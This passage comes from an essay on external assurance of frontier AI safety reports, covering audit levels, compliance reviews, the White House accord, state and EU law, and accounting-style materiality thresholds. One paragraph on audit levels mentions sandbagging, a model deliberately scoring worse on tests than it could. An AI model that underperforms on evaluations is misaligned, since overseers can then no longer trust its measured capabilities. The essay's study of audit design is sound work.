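Different test conditions can also explain why a company and an outsider publish different scores for the same model, even when both scores are accurate. Suppose a developer lets its model use tools and try each problem several times, and reports a score of 90%. An outside tester who allows one attempt without tools might report 60%.

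Two forecasters who each saw only one of these scores would disagree sharply about the model, largely because it was tested under different conditions. An assurer could confirm that 90% was the correct result under the developer's conditions and that the developer had described those conditions clearly, but readers would still have to choose between the scores. The lower score is probably better for comparing models that the outsider tested in the same way. The higher one may be more relevant for judging danger, since someone intent on misusing a model will set it up however works best.

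### Do companies act on the findings?

An outside finding can lower risk only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looked for public evidence that companies act on outside findings. It covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026.

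Casper and colleagues extracted 1,120 separate findings from the reports. Of these, 211 were adverse results about a named model or developer that could point to a real hazard by the standards of the companies' own safety frameworks. They classed 179 of the 211 as significant risks and searched for the company's response to each. They counted only specific and proportionate mitigations, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding.

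They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%). They also found signs that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, and the true share could be much lower. A company may keep a fix secret to avoid helping attackers or crediting its critics. The definition also counts only mitigations, so Anthropic's long investigation of the AISI incident would not qualify by itself. Other coders might also disagree about which mitigations are "proportionate".

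Outside assessors, though, gain little from a fix they can't see. An insurer that reads about a dangerous flaw and hears nothing further has to guess whether the flaw is still there, and different insurers will guess differently. Financial auditors have some leverage to get problems corrected, because a company that refuses to correct a material misstatement doesn't get a clean opinion. Most outside evaluators of AI have nothing similar to withhold. Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing the problem and verifying the fix, modelled on oversight in industries such as drugs, transport and finance.

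### Which of this work is assurance?

None of the outside reviews so far is assurance in the full accounting sense. METR's five reviews of Anthropic's reports come closest, since they have the basic form of attestation, but they lack criteria fixed in advance and a stated level of assurance. METR judged whether Anthropic's argument persuaded it, and another reviewer could reasonably have applied a different standard. The October 2026 review also falls short on evidence. It relied on a fuller version of the report under review, and an assurance practitioner could not normally reach a conclusion from that.

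METR could hardly have borrowed the criteria from elsewhere. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing and verifying is premature while companies make no standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. The blank survey answer that Anthropic counted as a "no" is an exception, since any two checkers with the answer sheets would agree about it. An auditor could give an ordinary assurance conclusion on claims like that one today, but probably not yet on whether the risk is "low".

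METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic and METR's four-company pilot are more like direct engagements, in which the practitioner does the measuring, but they again had no set criteria. AISI tested a model but gave no conclusion on a company's report. An auditor could draw evidence from the expert sessions and methodology reviews that OpenAI describes. The Belfer Center study is research on what companies do afterwards.

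## What kinds of assurance have been proposed or promised?

METR's reviews of Anthropic had no criteria fixed in advance and no stated level of assurance. Several groups have proposed schemes that would supply one or both. In September 2026, six American companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors. A clean result would mean something quite different under each scheme.

We can compare these schemes by whether they would catch the omission imagined earlier. Suppose a company asks two panels of biologists to rate how dangerous its model is, one panel rates it much more dangerous than the other does, and the company publishes only the milder ratings. Some of the schemes would probably catch this, and others would not include a check for it.

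### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if it is not on sale, for instance when staff use it internally or someone steals it. Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

The four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence to place in an auditor's conclusions about a company, not how good its safeguards are. An auditor could in principle conclude, with high assurance, that a company's safeguards are very poor.

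| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Readiness, as of January 2026 | Could it detect deliberate deception by the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a little non-public information | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities, interviews with key staff | Possible already | No |
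| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals, samples of logs, safety documents, staff in several departments | Rerunning some of the company's tests, checking that the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026 | Some selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as the company makes them | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment | Most of it |
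| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, short-notice inspections | Hardware checks, several independent audit teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment | Yes, except by wholly new methods |

At AAL-1, the auditor relies largely on what the company says. Brundage and colleagues give the example conclusion "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Such an auditor would probably not learn of the second panel of biologists, though the auditor's own tests might suggest that the published ratings were too mild.

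An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. Brundage and colleagues say this level can detect "cherry-picking" of favourable evaluations, and an auditor who reads the testing logs and interviews the biology team would have a fair chance of finding the second panel. But the auditor sees only samples and assumes that the company isn't actively lying. If staff had deleted the records and agreed on a story, the omission could go undetected. AAL-2 auditors would also look for sandbagging, in which the model itself does worse on tests than it could. This can happen even when the company is honest.

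AAL-3 removes most opportunities for concealment. The auditor would track the company's use of computing power closely enough to notice a large secret training run. But Brundage and colleagues think that someone who expected the company to cheat whenever it could would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. AAL-4, which is meant for people with that concern, draws on methods for verifying arms control treaties. Auditors might even destroy sample chips to check for tampering. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need such audits to verify an agreement on AI safety.

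They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's eleven-week study of research automation at Anthropic probably comes closest to AAL-2 so far. But it covered only one kind of risk, and an AAL-2 audit would also examine the company's practices more broadly.

The proposal also deals with conclusions that go out of date. Anthropic, for example, had already released a newer model by the time METR's October 2026 review appeared. Under what Brundage and colleagues call live certification, the auditor would state which model version and safeguards the conclusion depends on. A material change to either would suspend or downgrade the certificate pending review, so an insurer could see that an opinion had lapsed. Deciding which changes are material is difficult. A company may adjust a model every few days, and there is no consensus yet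 on how large a change should trigger a new review.

### Checking a company against its own framework

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) considers a narrower kind of assurance, in which an outside reviewer would assess whether a company is following its own safety framework. This largely solves the problem of finding criteria, because the company has already written them.

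Homewood and colleagues leave each company to decide who does the compliance review, what information the reviewer sees, how the reviewer judges compliance, what the public learns, how the findings affect development, and when the reviews happen. For each decision, they suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option. Two companies could therefore both advertise a compliance review even if one review was much more thorough than the other.

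A clean review would let an insurer treat the framework as a description of what the company does, not just what it intends to do. The insurer would learn a lot if the framework is specific, but little if it is vague or lax, because the company would then pass easily. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did several times in 2026, so a reader needs to know which version the reviewer used and what the company had recently removed.

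This kind of review is narrow because it checks only whether the company followed its framework. If the framework doesn't require the company to publish every panel's ratings, a reviewer could see both sets, notice that the published report omits one, and still correctly conclude that the company complied.

### An attestation on the published report

A conventional attestation would need no new institution, because a practitioner could assure a company's safety report under a general standard such as ISAE 3000.

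Technology companies already buy a similar kind of assurance, the SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy, mainly for the benefit of its customers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents. The service combines SOC 2 with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. It is meant to help customers choose a product, so outsiders would learn little from it about catastrophic risk, but it is an example of accountants and technical testers sharing one engagement.

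For a safety report, the practitioner might give reasonable assurance that the company ran the tests it lists, on the model versions it names, and got the scores it reports. The practitioner could exclude the company's claim that the overall risk is "low" from the opinion, as long as the exclusion was obvious. An insurer could then rely on the scores and judge for itself what they imply.

Whether the practitioner caught the missing panel would depend on the criteria. If they required the company to report every expert panel it convened, leaving one out would be a misstatement, and the practitioner would have good ways to look for it. For example, outside biologists are usually paid, so the company's invoices should show how many it hired. If the criteria required only that the published figures be correct, the report would pass.

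Accountants use "limited assurance" for an engagement under their own standards, while Brundage and colleagues use it for AAL-1, which they concede would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. An insurer that sees the phrase on an AI company's report would need to check which meaning applies.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and set up board committees to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers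 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, nobody announced a way to enforce it.

The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
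| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check whether the company is complying |

The auditors don't have to finish by any set date. The pledges are still voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord.

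Companies must have an auditor a month before they must have minimum standards, so for that month the auditor may have nothing to audit against. The standards are also internal, so each company can write its own. If a company asks its new auditor to help design the controls, the auditor will later have to judge its own work.

The auditors' job isn't entirely clear, either. In September, it was to assess whether the controls worked. In the December statement, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes, the internal team and the auditor are to "monitor model safety", which could mean watching a model's behaviour from day to day without reaching a conclusion on it. This may just be loose wording, and the contracts will presumably specify the job.

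Desai complains that the accord does not define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with work of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism seems right, and it matters for outsiders. By January 1, an insurer may know that all six companies have hired someone, but since all six promised to, the hiring itself will not help it tell a careful company from a careless one.

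The board committee is also the only reader of the auditors' findings named in the reported terms. A private report can make a company safer if the board acts on it, but it would not directly improve outsiders' estimates unless the company published it. An auditor whose task is to test controls might never read the system card, and then the panel of biologists would still be missing.

### State and European law

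California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none could apparently comply by saying so. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That gives outsiders some reason to trust what a company publishes, even without an auditor.

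*Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It adds that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Until that happens, outsiders will have to rely more on the companies' own claims than on government verification of them.

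California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53, so it too depends largely on what companies disclose. Similar laws can still differ on outside assessment, so an insurer can't infer much from a company's compliance without checking the relevant clause.

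The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and signing the Code of Practice is one way to show that they comply. Under the Code's July 2025 text, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own testing. A company can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to find any.

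The Code covers testing of the model but doesn't require anyone to give an opinion on whether the company's report is true. The company sends its report to the Commission's AI Office, along with any available reports from the outside evaluators. It has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office might therefore notice that an outside panel's ratings were much worse than the company's own, but an insurer relying on the published summary would know only if the summary mentioned it.

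### Plans for federal law and the Paris Call

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is one of the more detailed plans for federal law. It distinguishes compliance assurance (whether a developer follows its own framework) from adequacy assurance (whether the framework meets federal minimum standards). Homewood and colleagues' reviews would provide only compliance assurance. With both kinds of assurance, an insurer could compare two companies that had passed, because both frameworks would have met the same minimum standards.

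In ARI's plan, the government would do all the examining at first, because there is no healthy market of private verifiers yet. It would test models and keep a standing team to inspect each company's practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. ARI wants both because tests can reveal that a company did nothing when its model crossed a threshold, and inspections can reveal that it never ran the tests. Accredited private verifiers could later take over much of the compliance work, but the government would always judge adequacy itself.

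The Federal Reserve doesn't publish its ratings of individual banks. If AI examiners worked the same way, an insurer would know that a company was under supervision and might hear about penalties, but it wouldn't see the findings. ARI's proposal would help somewhat, because the regulator would publish every company's framework and companies would have to publish test results when they release a model.

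OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published blueprints for federal legislation, as ARI notes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined further legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside the companies. Evaluators on site would be harder to deceive than outsiders who see only what the company sends them. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft from June, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection, but neither it nor any of the other plans is law.

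The Paris Call is an international declaration from November 9, 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but nine companies, leaving out Japan's Sakana AI.

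The developers promised to support evaluation of their models by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. A company could keep that promise without changing anything. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This might be more useful to outside assessors, who currently have to compare scores from tests run under different conditions. But nobody would check that the repository was complete. A company could leave out ratings from a panel of biologists by calling them sensitive, which might be true if they concerned biological weapons.

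### Cost, secrecy and capture

Cost is the easiest objection to quantify. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year. ARI would regulate only developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training models. For a developer at that threshold, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 1% of training spending and a $5 million programme would cost 5%, while for the largest companies the fee would be trivial.

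Delaying a release by a month may cost a company more than the audit fee, and audits can cause delays because they take up the time of the staff who build and test the models. Brundage and colleagues propose checking slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and serious incidents as they happen, and automating the rest. That should reduce delays, though release reviews would still have to take place around the time of the release.

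Desai warns that an expensive process could exclude smaller developers and leave gaps in the market, and wants expectations to match the risks. A spending threshold like ARI's would spare small companies the cost, but it would also exempt one that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. ARI's other threshold is based on computing power. ARI concedes that this is an imperfect proxy for capability and would have the regulator adjust the threshold regularly.

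**Secrecy** is a concern for companies because an auditor with deep access could leak trade secrets or even the model itself. An auditor who works for several AI companies could also carry one's ideas to another, perhaps unintentionally. Companies in other industries face similar risks. During mergers, for example, they let a separate "clean team" study confidential files but keep it out of decisions where the information would create a conflict. AI companies could have auditors work on their premises, on monitored computers. Some software also lets an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. The case that auditors can work without exposing secrets is therefore fairly convincing for documents and interviews, but less so for the internals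 of a large model.

Outsiders worry that they will never see what the auditor found. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators. A public version can leave out a lot, as METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic did. With a standard format, readers would at least learn the audit's scope, its level of assurance and the reasons for its conclusions.

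ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish its confidential framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing that Congress needed to see it before legislating. Insurers need to see it too, because if they don't know what the government checks for, they can't tell what it means when the government lets a company release a model.

**Capture** is the danger that assessors come to serve the industry they are supposed to check. A private auditor may hesitate to criticise a client, and a regulator's staff may hope for jobs in the industry. ARI would route fees through a fund that the regulator controls, limit how much a verifier could earn from one developer, and restrict the movement of staff between verifiers and developers. Brundage and colleagues want similar safeguards, along with a body to oversee the auditors.

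Politicians can also capture a government examiner. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House recently had officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. If an administration wants a company to succeed, or has quarrelled with it, outsiders may reasonably wonder whether that influenced the examiners' findings.

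ARI's proposal would eventually use two examiners for each kind of risk, one chosen by the company and one assigned by the government. A marked difference between their findings would trigger a review. This would work well if one examiner were lenient, but less well if both came from the same small group of experts and shared the same blind spots, because their findings would then agree and no review would follow. The government would also keep doing some examinations itself, which would give outsiders a third opinion, though not one free of political pressure.

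| Scheme | What is checked | Who sees the result | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL audit (Brundage and colleagues) | The company's claims and its safety practices | The public in summary; the board, executives and sometimes regulators in full | No, a proposal |
| Compliance review (Homewood and colleagues) | Whether the company follows its own framework | Depends on the design | No, a proposal |
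| Attestation on a safety report | Whether the report meets named criteria | Readers of the report | No, companies could buy it voluntarily |
| White House accord | Whether internal controls work | A committee of the company's board | No, and there is no penalty |
| California's SB 53 | No outside check required, but companies disclose how they use outside evaluators | The public sees the disclosure | Yes, for the disclosure |
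| EU Code of Practice | The model, through outside testing | The AI Office; the public sometimes gets a summary | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding |
| ARI's blueprint | Whether the company follows its framework, and whether the framework is adequate | Mainly the regulator | It would be, if Congress enacted it |
| Paris Call | Models, "where appropriate" | The public, for non-sensitive findings | No |

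## What would count as a material error in a safety report?

Someone has to specify what a correct safety report looks like before an auditor can call a statement in one wrong. The auditor then has to decide whether the error is material, meaning that it could change a reasonable user's decision. Accountants have decades of practice at both, but mostly with financial figures.

### Is a safety framework a suitable benchmark?

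The IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) has the most detailed advice on judging non-financial reports. But ISSA 5000 covers only sustainability information, so an auditor of an AI safety report would more likely use ISAE 3000, which still applies to other non-financial subjects (IAASB, 2025). Both standards require the criteria for judging a report to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

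Practitioners may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from the law or from a recognised body that developed them openly, but not if a company wrote them for itself, because it may have chosen criteria that make it look good. Practitioners therefore have to check that an AI company's own safety framework passes all five tests.

Criteria are relevant if they produce information that helps users make decisions. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity helps an insurer because it describes an ability that could cause large claims. But the insurer also needs to know how likely an attack is and what it would cost, which the threshold doesn't cover. The IAASB adds that when a measurement is very uncertain, the criteria may be relevant only if they require the company to disclose the uncertainty. The criteria in a framework that let a company publish a test score without disclosing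 its uncertainty could therefore lack relevance.

Frameworks are probably weakest on completeness. Complete criteria lead to a report that covers everything material, including bad news. A framework mostly sets out what the company will do, with much less about what its reports must contain. A company could therefore publish only the milder of two expert panels' ratings without breaking its framework.

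Anthropic's CB-2 threshold might not be reliable, because two competent practitioners could read the same expert ratings and disagree about whether the model could stand in for a world-leading specialist. They would rarely disagree about whether a model had completed 20 of 100 listed tasks, but a threshold based on those tasks would be less relevant, because completing them may reveal little about whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

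Neutral criteria cover both favourable and unfavourable results. In the IAASB's example of an employee survey, the criteria may have to specify the questions and their wording, as well as requiring the company to publish the bad answers. Criteria also stop being neutral if a company arbitrarily changes them to remove poor results. AI companies often revise their frameworks, and may usually have a good reason. A practitioner would want the company to explain that reason in its report and, where possible, restate earlier results under the new criteria.

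The last test is whether readers can understand the report well enough to pick out what matters to them. An insurer without a biologist on staff would struggle with a 200-page system card. A shorter card would be easier to understand but could be less complete, and the IAASB leaves that balance to judgment.

A typical framework would probably provide suitable criteria for narrow claims, such as whether a score crossed a numerical threshold, but not for a whole safety report. The IAASB lets a company keep the suitable parts of its criteria and supplement the rest, so an AI company could add a reporting document that requires it to list every expert panel, test run and model version.

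### The 5% rule and its limits

In 1999, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, issued *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99). It defines a matter as material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable reader would consider it important.

Auditors need a materiality threshold to plan their work, and a common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit. For a company with a pre-tax profit of $200 million, the threshold is $10 million, so a $12 million overstatement would be material but a $3 million one would not.

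The SEC's staff accept a 5% rule as a first step, but warn that relying on it alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". In their example, errors overstate a company's net income by 4%, or two cents a share, so it earned about 50 cents a share but reported 52. If analysts had expected 51 cents, the errors would have made the company appear to beat expectations when it had missed them.

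A small error can also matter if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in trend, keeps the company within the terms of a loan, earns managers a bonus or conceals something illegal. In most of these cases, the error moves a figure across a threshold that someone cares about, like the thresholds in safety frameworks.

FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes a complaint by Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, that companies exploited the rule of thumb by deliberately recording errors below a percentage ceiling and then calling them immaterial. The SEC's staff answered that managers who misstate a figure on purpose presumably think investors will care about it. Intent is therefore evidence that an error is material, although it doesn't make the error material. By the same reasoning, an auditor who found that an AI company had deliberately dropped two bad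 results should be slow to accept that the omission doesn't matter.

Auditors also have to add errors up, and they can't always let one cancel another. If a company overstates its revenue by a material amount, its accounts are misleading even if it overstates its expenses by the same amount, so that the profit is right. Similarly, an AI company that exaggerated how well its filters block biological questions could not make up for that by being too pessimistic about cybersecurity.

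### Reports with no common unit

ISSA 5000, the IAASB's standard for sustainability assurance, takes effect for reporting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, though practitioners may use it earlier. Practitioners don't set one threshold for a whole sustainability report, such as a percentage of profit, because injuries, water use and board policies have no common unit. They "determine" a numerical threshold for each figure or group of similar figures. For qualitative statements, they "consider" materiality by thinking through what could make the statement misleading to its users.

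The IAASB's examples show how much the thresholds can vary. If a mining company reports its number of deaths, an error of one is probably material, however many there were. If a company aims to use at least 50% recycled material in its packaging and reports 51%, an overstatement of just over one percentage point is material because the company would have missed its goal. If a company is trying to recruit more women, the practitioner might tolerate an error of 6% in the share of new hires who are men but only 3% in the share who are women.

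Small errors can also add up to a material one. In another example, a company has four sites and a materiality threshold of 5,000 units of waste. To allow for errors that accumulate, the practitioner works to tighter limits of 3,000 or 4,000 units at each site. The errors turn out to be 2,550, 0, 1,977 and 1,052. Each is within its site's limit, but they total 5,579, so the company's figure is materially misstated. Small errors could add up in the same way in a safety report that draws on dozens of separate tests.

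The European Union requires companies above certain size thresholds to obtain limited assurance on their sustainability reports, but it has not yet adopted its own standard for that assurance. The EU had planned standards for reasonable assurance by October 2028, subject to a feasibility assessment, but a 2026 directive dropped that plan and gave the European Commission until July 1, 2027 to adopt a standard for limited assurance, according to Compliance & Risks' *EU Omnibus I Finalized*. The Commission is consulting on a draft until January 18, 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026). The draft adapts an international standard, almost certainly ISSA 5000. The Commission is staying with limited assurance to keep the burden on companies proportionate, according to Sustainability Online's *European Commission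 opens consultation on sustainability reporting assurance standards* (2026).

Under ISAE 3000, the threshold for a material error is the same for limited and reasonable assurance, because users need the same information either way.

### Twelve per cent or seventeen

Suppose an AI company's framework requires extra safeguards once a model can complete 20% of a certain kind of dangerous task. The company tests its model on 100 such tasks and reports a success rate of 12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 18%, the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The whole interval is below 20%, so the company reports that the model has not reached the threshold.

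An auditor repeats the test on 100 new tasks of the same kind. The model completes 17, which gives an interval of roughly 10% to 24%. If the true rate were exactly 20%, the model would complete 12 or fewer only about once in 40 tests, but 17 or fewer about once in four. The five-point gap is material because the company can no longer rule out a true rate at the 20% threshold, and a reader who had accepted the weaker safeguards might now object to them.

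A five-point gap elsewhere on the scale might not be material. If the company had reported 2% and the auditor had found 7%, the interval would run from about 2% to 12%, well below the threshold. If the figures had been 40% and 45%, the model would need the extra safeguards either way. A rule based on 5% of the reported figure would count all of these gaps as material.

The auditor can work out the tolerance before starting. The upper end of the interval is just below 20% with 13 successes and above 20% with 14. So if the company's grading software wrongly failed two correct answers, the error would be material.

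A material difference between two tests isn't necessarily an error by the company. Two fair tests of the same model would differ by five percentage points or more about a third of the time, so the auditor has to find out why the results differ. If the company's grading was faulty, 12% is a misstatement and the company needs to correct it. If neither test was faulty, the auditor can combine them, which gives 29 successes in 200 tasks and an interval of roughly 10% to 19%. In that case the company's conclusion still holds, though narrowly.

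The criteria must also specify how to compare a score with the threshold. If only the score counts, both 12% and 17% pass. If the interval around the score must also fall below the threshold, the result can depend on the formula for the interval. For 12 successes, the upper end is about 18% with the usual approximation but very slightly above 20% with a more exact method. A company that could choose the formula after seeing the score could therefore decide whether it had ruled out the threshold.

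### Where accounting is less help

Most material errors in financial accounts are large relative to profit, but an error in the estimated probability of a rare catastrophe can be material even if it is small in absolute terms. Suppose a company puts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident at 1 in 10,000, and the evidence supports 1 in 1,000. The difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it raises the expected loss from $1 million a year to $10 million. An insurer that relied on the report would charge about a tenth of what it should. For small probabilities, it makes more sense to define materiality as a ratio, so that an error by a factor of two, say, is material.

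**Omitted tests** can also mislead readers, even if every published figure is correct. Suppose a model's true success rate is 17%, and the company runs five sets of 100 tasks but publishes only the lowest score. On average, that score will be between 12% and 13%, so selective reporting alone can produce an error as large as the one in the example. Accounting rules list what a company must disclose, and auditors can look for missing debts by asking the company's banks, but no comparable list exists of the tests a safety report must contain.

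An auditor who finds the other four scores can judge directly whether they are material. If the company never ran an important test, the auditor has no result to compare and has to ask whether any plausible result would have changed a user's decision. The answer will often be yes when the test is for a dangerous ability that nobody has measured.

Some omissions protect the public. Under the IAASB's guidance, withholding confidential information is ordinarily a misstatement unless the criteria allow it, and established criteria may allow it in extremely rare cases where publication would do more harm than good. Instructions for making a weapon would clearly qualify. The examples that Anthropic left out of its public risk report in August 2026 are harder to classify, because METR thought they made the company's monitoring look weaker. Even if Anthropic had good reason to keep the details secret,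 learning whether they made the monitoring look stronger or weaker could reasonably have changed a reader's estimate of the risk. Criteria for safety reports could allow companies to withhold details but require them to disclose whether those details suggest higher or lower risk.

A **judgment** such as "the risk is low" has no units. Financial auditors assess some judgments, including whether a company is likely to stay in business for the next year, but those concern a defined period and a recognisable event. If a company doesn't define "low", an auditor can't tell how large an error in the evidence would make the claim false. Defining it as, for example, a chance below 1 in 1,000 a year would give the auditor something to check, though the estimate might still be very rough.

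Vague wording can also mislead without being false, as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" did when its private estimate was just below 2. I think an auditor should treat wording like this as a material omission if the exact figure would change how soon a reader expects the company to cross a threshold.

Finally, **users have different stakes**. Practitioners usually consider users' needs as a group rather than individually. When there are many possible readers, practitioners may limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant interests in common. An insurer mainly wants to know about losses its policy would cover. Shareholders can lose no more than their investment, so once an accident is big enough to bankrupt the company, they have no financial reason to care whether it costs $100 billion or $1 trillion, though the difference matters to the people who would be hurt.

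Some sustainability standards address this with "double materiality", which requires a company to consider both its finances and its effects on the world. The IAASB gives the example of a facility that regulators would investigate or close only after ten safety incidents. Investors and lenders care mostly about closure, but local people would reconsider working there after two incidents. The practitioner sets the materiality threshold at two incidents because the lower figure protects both groups. If the public counts as a user of AI safety reports, an auditor would also have to look for errors that don't affect investors.

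### Candidate yardsticks

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, offers one possible definition of serious harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm has to come from a single incident (Mayer Brown, 2025). Large developers already have to apply this definition, because they must send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

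It has the advantage of being the same for every company, and no company can rewrite it. But it is an incomplete test of materiality. It sets the size of the harm but not the probability at which a risk becomes "material", which is the word the auditor needs to define. It also leaves out harm that builds up gradually. A thousand separate cyberattacks that each did $5 million of damage would do $5 billion in total, but none of them would count.

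The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. An earlier version of the bill set it at 100 people rather than 50, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Fifty may be a sensible cut-off for a law, but an insurer or a hospital would still consider an accident that killed 40 people important.

A company's own thresholds are more useful to an auditor in practice, because they relate directly to test results and to what the company will do about them. An auditor could also start from a particular user's decision, for example by treating an error as material if it would change an insurer's premium by 10%. The yardsticks give different answers for the report that gave 12% when the right figure was 17%:

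| Yardstick | Is the error material? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the reported score | Yes, but so is an error of one task | Ignores how close the score is to the threshold |
| The company's own 20% threshold | Yes, because the company can no longer rule it out | The company can move the threshold |
| SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | Unclear until someone links the score to the chance of an incident | Sets no probability and ignores smaller harms |
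| A 10% change in an insurer's premium | Depends on the insurer's model | Varies between insurers and leaves out uninsured harm |

An auditor can use more than one of these. The 5% rule is a poor guide because it would flag almost any error. The auditor could apply each of the others wherever it gives a clear answer and use the strictest, following the IAASB's approach to double materiality. For many test results, the company's own threshold may be the only one that gives a clear answer. SB 53's definition would be more useful for deciding which topics a report can't leave out. Companies have often bought assurance on items in sustainability reports that hardly matter, and a legal list of serious harms would make that harder to do in safety reports.

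### Should companies set materiality themselves?

The best argument for letting AI companies set their own thresholds is that they know their models and tests better than anyone else. SB 53 reflects this view, and *Trust but Verify* warns that governments that act too early may lock in policies that don't work. A fixed rule could go out of date quickly. For example, if every new model can complete 95% of the tasks in a test, a 20% threshold on that test no longer distinguishes between them.

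Companies already make the first judgment about what is material in their financial and sustainability reports. But the assurance practitioner judges this separately, and if they can't agree about a misstatement, the practitioner may issue a qualified or adverse conclusion. Letting a company set materiality without that check would give it much more freedom than accountants allow.

Levitt's complaint shows how companies can use that freedom. A company that knows its auditor will ignore errors of up to five points can skew every result by four points in its favor. It could also define the report's users narrowly, for instance as its investors, and so exclude harm to anyone else. Two companies could get identical clean opinions even though one tolerated errors five times as large, and an insurer comparing them could not tell.

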